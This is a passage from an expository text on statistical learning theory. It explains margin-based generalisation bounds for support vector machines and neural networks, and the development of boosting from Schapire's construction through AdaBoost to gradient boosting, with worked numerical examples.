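A user can find the kernel and value of C that work best on a dataset by cross-validation, but this does not explain why SVMs avoid overfitting, and neither does the VC bound. On the postal digits, a kernel of degree 4 puts the hyperplane in a space of about 183 million dimensions, or a billion by Cortes and Vapnik's rougher estimate. Burges proved that the VC dimension of such a machine is one more than the number of dimensions. With 7,300 training examples, the bound is vacuous once the VC dimension reaches about 2,700. Yet the SVM of degree 4 misclassified only 4.3% of the test digits, while the linear one misclassified 12.0%. The error was still 4.3% at degree 7, where the space has ten million times as many dimensions by Cortes and Vapnik's estimate.

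Gaussian kernels are a more extreme case because their VC dimension is infinite. Burges's proof uses training points so far apart, compared with the kernel's width σ, that the kernel centred on each point has almost no effect at the others. If half the labels are +1 and half are −1, setting every multiplier to 1 and b to 0 gives an output very close to the correct label at every training point, whichever points have which label. Other multipliers work when the classes are unequal, so the machine can fit any labels. Burges knew that such machines often predicted very well and called this a "striking conundrum".

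### Large margins and capacity

Vapnik offered two explanations, one based on the margin and the other on the number of support vectors. The margin matters because hyperplanes that must keep their distance from the data can label it in fewer ways. Suppose that all inputs lie in a ball of radius R in the space of features, and that a hyperplane labels a point only if the point is at least Δ away from it. The VC dimension of these hyperplanes satisfies

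h ≤ min(⌈R²/Δ²⌉, d) + 1,

where d is now the number of dimensions of the feature space and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With R = 1 and Δ = 0.1, h is at most 101, whether the space has a thousand dimensions or a billion.

A short argument for hyperplanes through the origin shows why the bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. If these hyperplanes can label n points in every possible way with a margin of Δ, then for each labelling there is a vector w of length 1 with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ Δ for all n points. Adding up these inequalities gives w·Σyᵢxᵢ ≥ nΔ, so Σyᵢxᵢ has length at least nΔ. If the labels are chosen by tossing coins, the cross terms in ‖Σyᵢxᵢ‖² average out to zero. This leaves Σ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most nR² when every point lies within a distance R of the origin. For at least one labelling, the length is therefore at most R√n, so nΔ ≤ R√n and n ≤ R²/Δ². The same ratio appears in Novikoff's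 limit on the number of corrections a perceptron makes.

An SVM's margin is 1/‖w‖, so R²/Δ² equals R²‖w‖², and minimising ‖w‖² also minimises this limit on h. In *From Margin To Sparsity*, Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson put the ratio at about 600 for the 60,000 NIST digits. That would make h at most 601, lower than the 785 of an ordinary linear classifier on the raw pixels, even though the degree-4 feature space has about 16 billion dimensions. With h = 601, the confidence term in Vapnik's bound is 0.25, which is no longer vacuous but is still far above the 10% error rate of always answering "no".

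### Counting support vectors

Vapnik's other explanation does not use the VC dimension. Remove one example from the training set, train the SVM on the rest, and test it on the example left out. If that example was not a support vector, the boundary stays the same and the SVM still classifies the example correctly. If we do this for every example in turn, the number of mistakes can't exceed the number of support vectors. Each example left out is a fresh draw that played no part in training, so on average the share of mistakes equals the risk of an SVM trained on ℓ − 1 examples. Therefore

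expected risk ≤ (expected number of support vectors) / ℓ.

Cortes and Vapnik reported that this share can be as low as 0.03 on real problems. Their results for the postal digits follow, with their estimates of the number of dimensions.

| Degree | Dimensions | Support vectors per classifier | Share of training set | Test error, ten classifiers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 200 | 2.7% | 12.0% |
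| 2 | 33,000 | 127 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 148 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 10⁹ | 165 | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 10¹² | 175 | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| 6 | 10¹⁴ | 185 | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| 7 | 10¹⁶ | 190 | 2.6% | 4.3% |

The share bounds the error of a single classifier that separates one digit from the other nine, so we can't compare it with the combined error in the last column. Cortes and Vapnik found that no single classifier had a test error above 1.5%, while the bound was at most 3%. On the 60,000 NIST digits, the bound was roughly six to twelve times the measured error. For the digit 1, for example, 989 support vectors give a bound of 1.6%, and the classifier got 14 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, or 0.14%.

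These numbers are much better than the VC bound's, but the theorem is about averages over all possible training sets. Cortes and Vapnik used the number of support vectors from one training set in place of the average, and thought it remarkable that the bound held in all their experiments. The share of support vectors is also a poor guide to which machine is best. Between degrees 2 and 6 it rises by almost half while the test error falls. Burges also saw errors increase with fewer support vectors, and wrote that he had "yet to find a use for this bound".

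No one can guarantee in advance that there will be few support vectors. Graepel and colleagues imagine two classes that lie on parallel lines. Every training example is exactly at the margin and counts as a support vector, so the error bound is 100%, even though the SVM separates the classes perfectly.

Burges also quotes a theorem of Vapnik's that combines the two explanations. For hyperplanes through the origin that separate the training data,

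expected risk ≤ (expected value of R²/Δ²) / ℓ.

The multipliers in such a machine add up to ‖w‖², which is 1/Δ². The machine can misclassify an example left out of training only if that example's multiplier is at least 1/R², and at most R²/Δ² examples can meet this condition. If 600 is a typical value of R²/Δ² for the NIST digits, the expected risk is at most 1%, compared with measured errors of 0.1% to 0.6%. The theorem bounds only the average risk, and it does not strictly apply to Cortes and Vapnik's machines, which had a threshold and made a few training errors. Still, it is the best theoretical reason I know of from that period for expecting a large margin to help.

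### The margin comes from the data

A guarantee for one particular training set needs SRM, which requires the user to fix the nested sets before looking at the data. Vapnik's argument did not meet this requirement. It used sets of hyperplanes with a margin of at least 0.4, at least 0.2, at least 0.1 and so on. Whether a hyperplane has a margin of at least 0.1 depends on where the training examples are, so nobody can list the members of these sets in advance. Burges wrote that the original argument was "known to be flawed" for this reason, and referred readers to Vapnik's own book.

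Burges also noticed that the theorem applies to hyperplanes that leave new inputs inside the margin unlabelled, whereas an SVM has to label them. If the machine gives all these points the same label, or if we count them all as errors, the VC dimension is higher than the theorem allows. Burges could make the argument rigorous only for an odd family of "gap tolerant" classifiers, which resemble SVMs but count every point inside the margin or outside the ball as correct, so the proof does not cover SVMs themselves.

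The easier problem to fix is that we don't know the size of the margin beforehand. MLweb's *Margin-based error bound uniform in the margin* explains that one can make a bound hold for all margins at once. For example, we can allow a failure probability of η/2 for a margin of 1/2, η/4 for a margin of 1/4, and so on, so that the total is at most η. This loosens the bound only slightly, since even for the tenth margin, 1/1024, it adds only about 7 to a numerator that is often in the thousands.

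The harder part was to find a measure of capacity that takes the margin into account without letting the data decide which functions are in the set. Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues solved this in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies* (1998) by extending SRM to sets chosen in response to the data. Their result for margins starts from a single fixed set, such as all functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, and measures its capacity at a given scale Δ. The functions shatter some points at this scale if each point can be given a level, the same for all labellings, so that every labelling has a function at least Δ above the level at each point labelled +1 and at least Δ below it at each point labelled −1. The fat-shattering dimension is the largest number of points they can shatter at scale Δ, and for these linear functions it is at most R²/Δ².

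This makes the ghost-sample argument work again. If a function classifies the training set with a margin of Δ, any function whose outputs are within Δ/2 of it on both the training and ghost samples can take its place in the proof. We then need to count only a finite set of substitutes, and the fat-shattering dimension limits how large that set must be.

Shawe-Taylor and colleagues also had a more general version, in which the user decides beforehand how to measure the simplicity of a function on the sample. They called this measure "luckiness", and the margin is one example. The guarantee is strong if the data turn out to be simple, and weak but still valid if they don't. In a later paper, quoted in Herbrich and Graepel's *A PAC-Bayesian Margin Bound for Linear Classifiers*, Shawe-Taylor and Williamson concede that a Bayesian might see luckiness as a complicated way of encoding a prior.

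### How tight are the repaired bounds?

The repair was expensive. In the form that Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (1998) give in *Margin Distribution Bounds on Generalization*, the risk of a classifier with no training errors is at most

(2/ℓ) [k log₂(8eℓ/k) log₂(32ℓ) + log₂(8ℓ/η)], with k = 64R²/Δ².

For 60,000 digits and a ratio of 600, k is 38,400 and the bound on the error rate is about 136, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. Graepel and colleagues calculated that it would take more than 410 million digits to bring the bound down to 11%. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues wrote that their result explained the SVM's impressive performance. The result explains why the number of dimensions need not matter, but it can't explain an error below 1% on 60,000 examples.

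Their bound also depends on the smallest margin in the training set, so a single mislabelled example can make it useless. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini replaced the smallest margin with a measure that depends on the whole training set. If D² is the sum of the squared amounts by which examples fall short of the margin Δ, then R² in the bound becomes roughly (R + D)², plus a smaller term. This gave some theoretical support to slack variables, which until then had mostly been a practical device.

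Another approach is to measure how well a set of functions can fit random labels on the actual training inputs. Each example gets a label sᵢ of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity is the largest value of (1/ℓ) Σ sᵢf(xᵢ) that any function in the set can reach, averaged over all possible labellings. For classifiers with outputs of ±1, it is 1 if they can fit any labels on these inputs and close to 0 if they can hardly fit random labels. Koltchinskii's *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* suggested using it as the penalty in SRM, and described the usual penalties based on VC dimension as conservative upper bounds on it. Unlike the Rademacher complexity, the VC dimension is based on the worst possible arrangement of inputs.

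Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved risk bounds of this kind and showed how to work out the complexity of functions built from simpler ones. For linear functions with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, the best match to the coin tosses is the w that points in the direction of Σsᵢxᵢ. The complexity is therefore the average length of that vector divided by ℓ, which is at most R/√ℓ by the same calculation as before. In a form that is now standard, the risk is at most the share of training examples with a margin below Δ, plus

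2R/(Δ√ℓ) + √(ln(1/η)/(2ℓ)).

For the digits this sum is about 0.2, which is a great improvement on 136.

Langford and Shawe-Taylor, in *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, complained that margin bounds often guaranteed only that the error rate would be below 1. Their proof uses the fact that a hyperplane with a large margin can be tilted slightly without misclassifying the training data. If no training example is inside the margin, a classifier that picks a randomly tilted hyperplane for each new input has a risk of at most about 9R²/(2Δ²ℓ) for large samples. The original hyperplane can be wrong only where at least half of the tilted ones are wrong, so its risk is at most twice as high. On the digits, the bounds are about 5% for the random classifier and 10% for the SVM, and the latter is about the same as the error rate of always answering "no".

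Loose bounds can still lead to useful advice. Herbrich and Graepel proved a bound that depends on a normalised margin, in which each example's distance from the hyperplane is divided by the length of its feature vector. An SVM maximises this margin only if all feature vectors have the same length. They therefore recommended replacing K(x, z) with K(x, z)/√(K(x, x)K(z, z)), which gives every vector a length of 1. On two small datasets (thyroid disease and sonar signals), this change lowered the test error for almost every degree of polynomial kernel they tried. Gaussian kernels don't need the correction because K(x, x) is already 1.

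Burges tested whether a loose bound could still help to choose a kernel. Burges trained Gaussian SVMs of different widths on 10,000 NIST digits, tested them on 60,000, and put R²/Δ² into the VC bound in place of h. The bound was about 100 times the measured error, but in the case Burges plotted, both were lowest at the same width. For the digits 2 to 9, the value of σ² that minimised the bound was within a factor of two of the best value, and for the digit 1 the result was inconclusive. The share of support vectors was a tighter bound but had no minimum in the range tested, so it could not be used to choose a width.

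This is encouraging for SRM, which only needs the bound to put the candidates in roughly the right order. But the result covers only one kind of kernel on one dataset, and the calculation relies on the argument that Burges had just called flawed. Burges concluded that SRM did not rigorously explain why SVMs predict well, though there was good reason to expect methods that minimise R²/Δ² to do better.

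### The same theory for perceptrons and neural networks

Even a tight margin bound would not have shown that SVMs were better than other methods, as Graepel and colleagues argued using the perceptron. By Novikoff's theorem, if some hyperplane separates the data with a large margin, the perceptron procedure finishes after few corrections. Its solution therefore depends on few training examples, even if its own margin is small.

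A classifier that depends on only n of the ℓ training examples, and gets all the others right, has in effect passed a test on those others. Allowing for every possible choice of the n examples gives a bound on the classifier's error that holds with high probability and does not depend on the margin. For the ten digit classifiers, this bound was between 8.6% and 19.6% for SVMs and between 6.0% and 14.6% for perceptrons with the same kernel. The perceptrons had smaller bounds because they depended on fewer training examples. On the test set, however, the SVM had the lower error for five digits, the perceptron for one, and they tied on the other four. The differences were at most 0.1 percentage points, so the kernel may be mostly responsible for the good results.

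Margin theory also applied to neural networks. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, noted that earlier results required at least as many training examples as weights, up to a constant factor. Networks often did well with far fewer examples. Bartlett proved that if a network has small weights and a small squared error on the training set, its risk depends on the size of the weights rather than their number.

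The squared error matters because it gives the network something like a margin. Training pushes the outputs towards +1 and −1, so a low squared error means that most outputs are well away from zero. If the mean squared error is 0.01, at most 4% of the training examples can have an output with the wrong sign or a size below 0.5. In a shorter conference paper, *For valid generalization ...*, Bartlett considers networks in which the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most A. With one hidden layer and d inputs between −B and B, the fat-shattering dimension grows no faster than

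B²A⁶ (ln d)/Δ⁴,

apart from logarithmic factors. The number of hidden units does not appear, and it can be as large as the user likes. The VC dimension of this set of networks is infinite, as it is for Gaussian SVMs.

This could explain why networks with so many weights did so well, which had puzzled LeCun and colleagues, and it fits their guess about small starting weights. It also supports weight decay and stopping training early. But Bartlett did not measure the weights of any trained network, and the bounds get much worse with depth. Doubling A multiplies the number of examples required by 64 for a network with two layers of weights, and by about a billion for one with five.

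In 1999 Vapnik still attributed the success of neural networks to their designers choosing architectures with a small enough VC dimension. Bartlett's result provided another explanation. Training a network with weight decay and training an SVM both favour fitting the data with a large margin and small weights. The SVM has the advantages of a tighter bound and a guarantee of finding the best compromise between these aims for its kernel, but neither implies that it will make fewer errors than a network that learns its own features.

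The theory justified working in a space with billions of dimensions, since a large margin can provably make up for them. But the size of the margin depends on the kernel, and the bounds don't show which kernels will produce a large one for a new problem. Burges warned that "the kernel is a very big rug under which to sweep parameters", and listed the choice of kernel as perhaps the biggest limitation of SVMs.

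## How does boosting turn weak classifiers into a strong one?

Boosting trains a series of simple classifiers, each time giving more weight to the examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and then takes a weighted vote. This adds features one at a time during training, whereas the user of an SVM chooses them in advance by choosing a kernel. The idea came from Valiant's theory of PAC learning. Vapnik had no part in developing boosting, although researchers later used his theory to analyse it.

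### The question of Kearns and Valiant

In 1988 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a method slightly better than guessing can be turned into an accurate one. A strong learner, in their terms, is a PAC learner, which can efficiently reach any risk above zero. A weak learner only has to reach a risk of ½ − δ on a problem with two labels, where δ may be small but must not shrink too fast as the problem grows. Both must succeed for every distribution of examples.

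Schapire (1990) proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* that weak and strong learning are equivalent as long as the weak learner works for every distribution of inputs. If no efficient method can learn a class of concepts with 99.9% accuracy, then for some distribution no efficient method can do even slightly better than guessing. There had been good reasons to expect otherwise. Taking a majority vote over many runs of the weak learner does not help if every run makes the same mistakes. Kearns and Valiant had also found a class of logical formulas that has a weak learner but no strong one when all inputs are equally likely.

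The proof uses the "every distribution" condition to make the weak learner produce three different classifiers. The learner trains the first, g₁, on the original distribution. It trains the second, g₂, on examples selected so that g₁ is right on only half of them, which is no better than chance. It trains the third, g₃, only on examples where g₁ and g₂ disagree. The final answer is the majority vote of the three.

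Suppose each classifier has an error of a on the distribution it trained on. Let s be the probability, under the original distribution, that g₁ and g₂ are both wrong, and u the probability that only g₂ is wrong. In the second distribution, the mistakes of g₁ have gone from a total probability of a to ½, and its correct answers from 1 − a to ½. The error of g₂ there is therefore

s/(2a) + u/(2(1 − a)) = a.

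The vote is wrong if g₁ and g₂ are both wrong, or if they disagree and g₃ is wrong. This has a probability of s + a(u + a − s). If we take u from the first equation and put it into this expression, s cancels and the error of the vote is

3a² − 2a³.

A vote of three classifiers that made their mistakes independently would have exactly the same error. With a = 0.4, the vote has an error of 0.352. We can treat this vote as a single classifier and combine three such votes in the same way, which lowers the error to 0.284. After six levels the error is about 0.0024, and the final classifier contains up to 729 weak ones.

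In *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, Freund (1990) replaced the nested votes with one large vote that needs as few classifiers as possible. But his method required the user to know δ beforehand, which nobody does in practice.

### AdaBoost

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire removed this requirement with AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting". They presented it in 1995 and gave the full account in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (1997). By then both worked at AT&T, which had hired Vapnik.

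They explain the idea with a gambler who wants a program to predict horse races. An expert can't state a complete betting strategy, but when shown the data for a few particular races, he easily finds a rule of thumb, such as betting on the horse that has won most often recently. The gambler has to decide which races to show the expert each time, and how to combine the rules. AdaBoost makes both decisions as follows, with labels of +1 and −1:

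1. Give each of the ℓ training examples the same weight, pᵢ = 1/ℓ.
2. Train the weak learner on the weighted examples to get a classifier g.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that g gets wrong. This is its weighted error, ε.
4. Give g a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
5. Multiply the weight of each example that g got wrong by e^α and the weight of each one it got right by e^(−α). Then divide all the weights by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again.
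6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for T rounds. The final classifier is the sign of F(x) = α₁g₁(x) + … + α_T g_T(x).

A weak learner that can't handle weights can train on a random sample drawn in proportion to them. The vote α is zero for a classifier with an error of one half and grows as the error falls. If the error is above one half, α is negative, and the vote counts the opposite of the classifier's prediction.

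Suppose there are ten examples, each with a weight of 0.1, and the first classifier gets three of them wrong. Then ε = 0.3 and α = ½ ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.42. The weights of the three mistakes rise to 0.153, and those of the other seven examples fall to 0.065. Dividing by the total, Z = 0.917, gives each mistake a weight of 0.167 and each of the other examples 0.071. The three mistakes now have half the total weight, so the first classifier would do no better than random guessing on the new weights. Schapire's second distribution had the same property.

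Suppose the second classifier gets two other examples wrong, and the third gets three others wrong. Their weighted errors are 0.143 and 0.125, and their votes are 0.90 and 0.97.

| Examples | Wrong in round | Weight in round 1 | Weight in round 2 | Weight in round 3 | Margin of the final vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.097 | 0.63 |
| Two | 2 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.250 | 0.22 |
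| Three | 3 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.042 | 0.15 |
| Two | None | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.042 | 1.00 |

The classifiers made three, two and three mistakes, but their weighted vote is right on all ten examples. The last column gives each example's margin, which for a vote is the weighted share of correct votes minus the weighted share of wrong ones.

### Why the training error falls

Freund and Schapire proved that the share of training examples that the final vote gets wrong is at most the product of 2√(ε(1 − ε)) over all rounds. To see why, note that step 5 multiplies the weight of example i by exp(−αyᵢg(xᵢ)) and divides it by Z, since yᵢg(xᵢ) is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a mistake. After T rounds, its weight is therefore

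exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) / (ℓ Z₁Z₂…Z_T).

The weights add up to 1, so

(1/ℓ) Σ exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) = Z₁Z₂…Z_T.

If the vote gets example i wrong, yᵢF(xᵢ) is zero or negative, so the exponential is at least 1. For all other examples, the exponential is positive. The left-hand side is therefore at least the training error, and so is the product of the Zs.

It remains to work out Z for one round. The examples that g gets right have a total weight of 1 − ε and the others have ε, so

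Z = (1 − ε)e^(−α) + εe^α.

Setting the slope with respect to α to zero gives e^(2α) = (1 − ε)/ε, so α is the vote in step 4. With this α, both terms equal √(ε(1 − ε)) and Z = 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which completes the proof.

If the weighted error is 0.3 in every round, each round multiplies the bound by 0.917, and after 100 rounds it is 0.00016. One mistake in 6,000 training examples would be an error of 0.00017, which is above the bound, so the vote must get every example right. With weaker classifiers, whose error is 0.45 in every round, reaching the same bound takes about 1,700 rounds. If every error is at most ½ − δ, the training error after T rounds is at most exp(−2Tδ²). The user doesn't need to know δ, and an unusually good classifier in any one round lowers the bound further.

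The theorem assumes that the weak learner's weighted error stays below one half as the weights shift towards the hardest examples. In practice this error tends to rise from round to round and may approach one half. With more than two classes, even the first round can be a problem, because getting the error below one half is then much harder than doing better than random guessing. On one artificial problem of this kind, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, used decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. One stump had a test error of 49.5%, and boosting reduced it only to 49.3%. When they had each stump output a set of plausible labels and penalised each kind of confusion separately, boosting reduced the error to 12.8%.

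### When training error is already zero

A low training error is not enough, as the memorising program for postal digits showed. Freund and Schapire first turned to Vapnik's SRM to decide when to stop. If the weak classifiers come from a set with VC dimension h ≥ 2, a vote of T of them has a VC dimension of at most

2(h + 1)(T + 1) log₂(e(T + 1)).

For h = 2 and T = 1,000 this is about 68,500, so the VC bound would be vacuous even with the 60,000 training images of MNIST. By this analysis, boosting should begin to overfit after a moderate number of rounds. But Freund and Schapire's first experiments showed little overfitting even after hundreds of rounds, so they warned that SRM might stop too early and suggested using held-out examples instead.

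Harris Drucker and Corinna Cortes, who had both worked with Vapnik's ideas at Bell Labs, were the first to report that test error could keep falling after training error had reached zero. Schapire and colleagues gave an example using pictures of the 26 capital letters. A single decision tree, trained with the standard program C4.5, got 13.8% of the test letters wrong. Bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives all trees an equal vote, reduced this to 6.6% with 1,000 trees. AdaBoost reduced it to 3.1%, also with 1,000 trees.

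AdaBoost's training error was zero after five trees, when its test error was still 8.4%. The other 995 trees could not lower the training error, but they removed almost two thirds of the test errors. The combined trees had more than two million nodes. According to *Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000), the statistician Leo Breiman called AdaBoost with trees the "best off-the-shelf classifier in the world" in 1996.

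### The margin explanation

Schapire and colleagues argued that training error is too crude a measure because it ignores the margin, or how clearly the vote is won. The share of training letters with a margin below 0.5 fell from 7.7% after five trees to zero after 100. AdaBoost gives most weight to the examples with the smallest yF, which also have the smallest margins, and it continues to do so even after it classifies them all correctly.

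They proved that, with high probability, the risk of any weighted vote is at most the share of training examples with a margin of Δ or less, plus a term that shrinks roughly like

√(ln ℓ · ln m / (ℓΔ²)),

where m is the number of different weak classifiers the learner could have produced. The number of rounds does not appear. For an infinite set of weak classifiers, its VC dimension takes the place of ln m, apart from logarithmic factors.

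The proof replaces the full vote with a small committee of k classifiers, drawn at random with probabilities proportional to their weights in the vote and then counted equally. If an example has a margin above Δ, the probability that the committee's margin on it is below Δ/2 is at most exp(−kΔ²/8), however many classifiers are in the full vote. There are at most m^k possible committees, so the union bound applies to them as it does to any finite set of functions. A vote with large margins is therefore close to a simple rule, even if the vote itself is complicated.

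Suppose the learner can choose from a million weak classifiers and every training example has a margin above 0.5. With 60,000 examples, the proof uses a committee of about 134 members and guarantees, with 99% probability, that the risk is below 16%. With 10,000 examples, the bound rises to 35%. Schapire and colleagues admitted that their bounds were very loose and became meaningful only with tens of thousands of examples. Koltchinskii and Panchenko later proved better bounds in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers* (2002).

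A companion theorem shows that AdaBoost does produce large margins if the weak classifiers are good enough. The share of training examples with a margin of at most Δ is no more than the product over all rounds of

2√(ε^(1−Δ) (1 − ε)^(1+Δ)).

When Δ = 0, this is the training-error theorem. If the weighted error is 0.3 in every round, at most 1.1% of the examples have a margin of 0.1 or less after 100 rounds, and at most 0.013% after 200.

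The explanation also identifies cases where voting should fail. Schapire and colleagues considered extremely simple weak classifiers, which either give the same label everywhere or give one label at a single point and the other label everywhere else. A vote of about 2ℓ of them can fit any labels on ℓ examples. AdaBoost would eventually find such a vote, which would predict new examples very poorly. Its margins would all be tiny, on the order of 1/ℓ, so the margin bound does not wrongly imply that the vote would predict well.

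Schapire and colleagues compared boosting with the SVM and drew on the margin bounds for separating planes. If the outputs of the weak classifiers are treated as features, both methods look for a linear classifier with a large margin in a high-dimensional space. The SVM measures the size of the weights by their Euclidean length, while boosting uses the sum of their absolute values. The SVM uses a kernel to handle all the features at once, whereas AdaBoost uses the weak learner to add one feature per round. The theory of margins therefore covered both methods, but for boosting it came only after the algorithm had been invented.

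### Breiman's counter-example

If large margins explain why boosting works, an algorithm that produces larger ones should work better. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested this with a variant of AdaBoost called arc-gv. It changes only the vote of each new classifier, which becomes

α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε) − ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the smallest margin of any training example in the vote so far. Given good enough weak classifiers, the smallest margin converges to the largest value possible. Breiman used trees with a fixed number of leaves, so that both methods would combine classifiers of equal complexity. With trees of 16 leaves, arc-gv had larger margins across the whole training set, but in almost every case its test error was higher. He concluded that the margin explanation was "not complete".

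For several years, no one had a good answer to this serious objection. Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 rounds and got the same result, then looked at the shape of the trees. The following figures are averages over ten random splits of each dataset.

| Dataset | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
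|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 3.04% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 3.46% | 7.69% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA sequences) | 3.18% | 3.45% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

All the trees had 16 leaves, but arc-gv's were deeper. A deep tree puts some examples through a long series of tests and can isolate small groups of them, so Reyzin and Schapire argued that it overfits more easily. The gap between the training and test errors of individual trees was larger for arc-gv on all five datasets. Since the margin bound also depends on the complexity of the weak classifiers, it does not imply that arc-gv should have a lower test error.

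They next used decision stumps, which all have the same complexity. AdaBoost had a lower test error on four of the five datasets, though most of the differences were small. Arc-gv had a larger minimum margin on three, but its average margins were far lower, at 0.05 to 0.14 against AdaBoost's 0.20 to 0.36. It had raised the lowest margins at the expense of nearly all the others. The bound of Schapire and colleagues depends on the whole distribution of margins, so this result does not contradict it either.

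Reyzin and Schapire's reply shows that Breiman's experiment did not refute the theory, but its evidence is uneven. On the digits 1 and 7, arc-gv's error was almost twice AdaBoost's, though its trees were only 0.06 of a level deeper. They also could not find weak classifiers of constant complexity that gave arc-gv larger margins overall, so they could not run the decisive test. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues later proved a bound based on the Emargin, a quantity that depends on the margins of all the examples, and showed that it is sharper than Breiman's bound, which is based on the smallest margin. In their experiments, AdaBoost usually had both a larger Emargin and a lower test error than a rival that maximises the smallest margin. But researchers have since used linear programming to improve an ensemble's margins without changing its complexity, and test error did not improve. Large margins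 are probably part of the reason boosting works, but nobody has shown that they fully explain it.

### Boosting as stagewise fitting

Friedman and colleagues, three statisticians at Stanford, thought that talk of weak learners and committees had made boosting seem more mysterious than it was. They showed that every step of AdaBoost follows from trying to minimise the exponential loss,

(1/ℓ) Σ exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)),

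by adding one classifier at a time and never going back to change the earlier ones. Statisticians call this stagewise fitting.

Suppose we already have F and want to add αg. The loss of example i becomes exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) · exp(−αyᵢg(xᵢ)). The first factor is fixed and proportional to the weight that AdaBoost gives the example. The total loss is therefore proportional to (1 − ε)e^(−α) + εe^α, the same expression as in the proof of the training-error theorem. For any positive α, it is lowest when g has the smallest weighted error, and the best α is then ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε). AdaBoost chooses g and α this way, except that a real weak learner finds a good g rather than the best one.

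The exponential loss also gives F a meaning. Let P be the probability that the label is +1 for a given x. The expected loss there is Pe^(−F) + (1 − P)e^F, which is lowest at

F = ½ ln(P/(1 − P)).

Solving for P gives 1/(1 + e^(−2F)), so an output of 1 corresponds to a probability of 88%. Statisticians had long used almost the same formula in logistic regression, where F is a weighted sum of the inputs.

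This account explains why AdaBoost keeps changing after the training error reaches zero. The exponential loss is still positive, and larger outputs on the correct side reduce it further. But the account doesn't explain why the test error falls, because a vote of sufficiently flexible classifiers can also drive the exponential loss towards zero on random labels.

### Noisy labels

The exponential loss also causes boosting's best-known weakness, its sensitivity to mislabeled examples. If yF = −3, so that the vote is confidently wrong, the exponential loss is e³, or about 20, while the SVM's hinge loss is only 4. The heavy penalty is useful when the label is correct, because it focuses the next classifiers on a real mistake, but if the label is wrong, AdaBoost puts more and more weight on an example that should be ignored.

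The weights can grow quickly. In each round, AdaBoost divides the weight of every misclassified example by 2ε, where ε is the classifier's weighted error. If ε = 0.3, the weight grows by a factor of 1.67. Suppose one of 1,000 training examples is mislabeled, and each weak classifier predicts its correct label. After ten rounds, that example has about 17% of the total weight. If 50 of the 1,000 are mislabeled, their share of the weight rises from 5% to 23% in three rounds. Soon afterwards, the weak learner must either fit the wrong labels or accept a weighted error close to one half. An SVM with slack variables limits the influence of mislabeled examples, because no multiplier can exceed C.

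One remedy is a loss that grows more slowly. Friedman and colleagues proposed LogitBoost, which uses the loss from logistic regression, ln(1 + e^(−2yF)). For small outputs it nearly matches the exponential loss, apart from a constant, but at yF = −3 it is about 6 instead of 20. For badly misclassified examples it rises almost linearly, which limits each example's influence on the next classifier. They also tried the squared error, (y − F)², which worked quite well but not as well as losses that keep falling as yF rises, probably because it penalises large correct outputs.

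### Gradient boosting

Because boosting can be seen as a way of minimising a loss, the user can choose a different loss for each problem. *Boosting Algorithms as Gradient Descent* presents AdaBoost and several other voting methods as the same procedure with different losses and step sizes. In *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001), Jerome Friedman developed a general version for trees that is now known as gradient boosting.

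Gradient boosting computes the slope of the loss with respect to each prediction F(xᵢ), whereas backpropagation computes it with respect to each weight in a network. The negative slope gives the direction and strength of the change each prediction needs. These values exist only for the training examples, so the program fits a small tree to them to extend the correction to new inputs. It then adds a multiple of the tree to F and repeats.

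With the loss ½(y − F)², the negative slope is y − F, the amount by which the prediction is too low. Suppose four houses of increasing size are priced at 10, 12, 20 and 22. The program starts by predicting the average, 16, for every house, so the corrections are −6, −4, 4 and 6. The best stump separates the two smaller houses from the two larger ones and predicts −5 and +5. Adding these values in full to the starting prediction gives 11, 11, 21 and 21, and the sum of the squared errors falls from 104 to 4. The next stump is fitted to the new corrections, −1, 1, −1 and 1.

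Users usually add only a fraction of each tree's prediction, often a tenth or less. In the example, the first step would then change the predictions only to 15.5 and 16.5. Smaller steps require many more trees, but the model usually predicts better on new data because no single tree has much influence.

The same program can predict prices, probabilities or class labels, and it needs only a loss whose slope it can compute. It is still one of the strongest methods for data in tables. Unlike an SVM, it is not guaranteed to find the best function for its settings, because it never revises earlier trees. Users must also choose the size of the trees, the fraction of each tree's prediction to add and the number of rounds. They normally do so by measuring the error on held-out examples, and they stop adding trees when that error no longer falls.

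## What do bagging and random forests add?

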